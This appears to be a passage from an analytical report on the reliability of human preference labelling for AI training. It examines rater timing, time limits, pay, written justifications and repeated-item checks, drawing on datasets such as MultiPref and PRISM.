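Response times depended partly on text length, with a correlation of 0.47 for a typical rater. Faster choices went with slightly more agreement among the four raters, but the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08, so speed accounts for less than 1% of the variation. When texts of similar length were grouped, the correlation weakened to −0.05.

MultiPref isn't an ideal test, because its recorded times include the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, rating several qualities separately and justifying their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks might show a stronger link. The result is also about agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the fast labels were more often wrong.

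### Flagging very fast labels

Labelling companies could use recorded times to flag suspicious work. A single cutoff would tend to flag short texts more often than long ones, since raters in MultiPref usually took longer over longer texts. A better rule would compare each time with the minimum needed to read that item. Even a lenient version of this rule might flag a large share of the lawyers' comparisons, which as a group were right more often than not.

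Discarding fast labels can make the majority vote less accurate. If the lawyers' figures reflect real accuracy and their errors are independent, a majority of five slow judgments would be right about 85% of the time. A majority of nine judgments drawn equally from the fast and slow halves would be right about 87% of the time, despite their lower average accuracy. This holds only if the fast judgments are better than chance, which can't be determined from labelling times alone.

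A slow, steady pace doesn't prove that a rater is careful. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the researchers logged their times as a check on quality. The raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, yet their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07.

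The researchers attribute this to taste, partly because most raters' overall choices were consistent with their own ratings of qualities such as empathy and engagement. This consistency makes random clicking unlikely, but a rater who picked a story at a glance and then marked it as better on every quality would look just as consistent. There is no gold label for a good story, so the times don't show whether the fastest rater was careless or just a fast reader.

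### Longer limits and hourly pay

A longer limit can help only raters who would use the extra time. The lawyers had 20 minutes but typically used two, and varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds had made little difference to debate judges. QuALITY's untimed readers did much better than its timed ones, but their task was to read the whole story. Raters may need a reason to use extra time as well as the time itself.

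A randomized test would need only about 950 labels under each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, like the one between the lawyers' fast and slow comparisons. It would need more if each rater supplied many labels, but the lawyers alone produced 1,530.

Pay may affect how much of the available time raters use. The seven story raters each received a flat $100 for all 60 pairs, which comes to about $55 an hour at the fastest rater's median pace and about $14 at the slowest's. A flat fee rewards speed, and an hourly wage would remove that reward. But OpenAI introduced hourly pay together with new training and instructions in 2020, and Chang and colleagues combined higher pay with instructions to be careful, so neither group measured the effect of pay alone. An hourly wage also doesn't stop a rater from skimming and then doing nothing for a few minutes.

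### Asking for reasons

Requiring raters to explain their choices might force them to read, and in one study it added little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four people compare pairs of long answers to difficult questions about a document. Under the full procedure, raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to say why, chose the better answer and briefly explained the choice. Excluding outliers such as breaks, this took an average of 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for only choosing the better answer.

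A typical rater marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes. The extra 36 seconds allow only about three and a half seconds per passage, so unless the pairs differed in difficulty, raters must have done most of the marking in time they would otherwise have spent reading or deciding. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that raters had to read both answers closely and work out their reasons before choosing, so writing the reasons down added little time.

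The 9% figure therefore applies to people who already read carefully. Having to mark specific faults could multiply the time taken by someone who would otherwise choose in 20 seconds, which would be the purpose of the requirement. The requirement could also fail, because a rater can choose at a glance and then look for a few faults in the losing answer.

CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether explaining a choice made it more accurate. When all four raters judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on the better answer (κ = 0.47), but there is no matching figure for choices made without explanations. The study also had a language model rewrite the passages that raters disliked. Training on the before-and-after versions produced a better model than training on the choices alone. People's preferences put it 169 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning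 about 73% of comparisons. This shows that knowing what is wrong with an answer is useful for training, but it doesn't show whether raters picked the right answer.

### Repeating a question

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks that don't require timing data or gold labels, including showing raters the same item again later. They looked for such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases where someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave 47 points and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt, which suggests that they hadn't read it the first time.

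Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 cases and judged that 25 concerned content about which nobody would have a real preference, while only four looked like confusion or inattention. More time wouldn't give a rater a stable opinion about a greeting. Repeating a comparison also won't reveal consistent shortcuts, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it again. They worked mainly with ratings that other teams had already collected, and ran a small survey to see whether rewording a prompt changed its rating. They did not test longer time limits, different pay or flagging raters by speed. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings would produce a better reward model.
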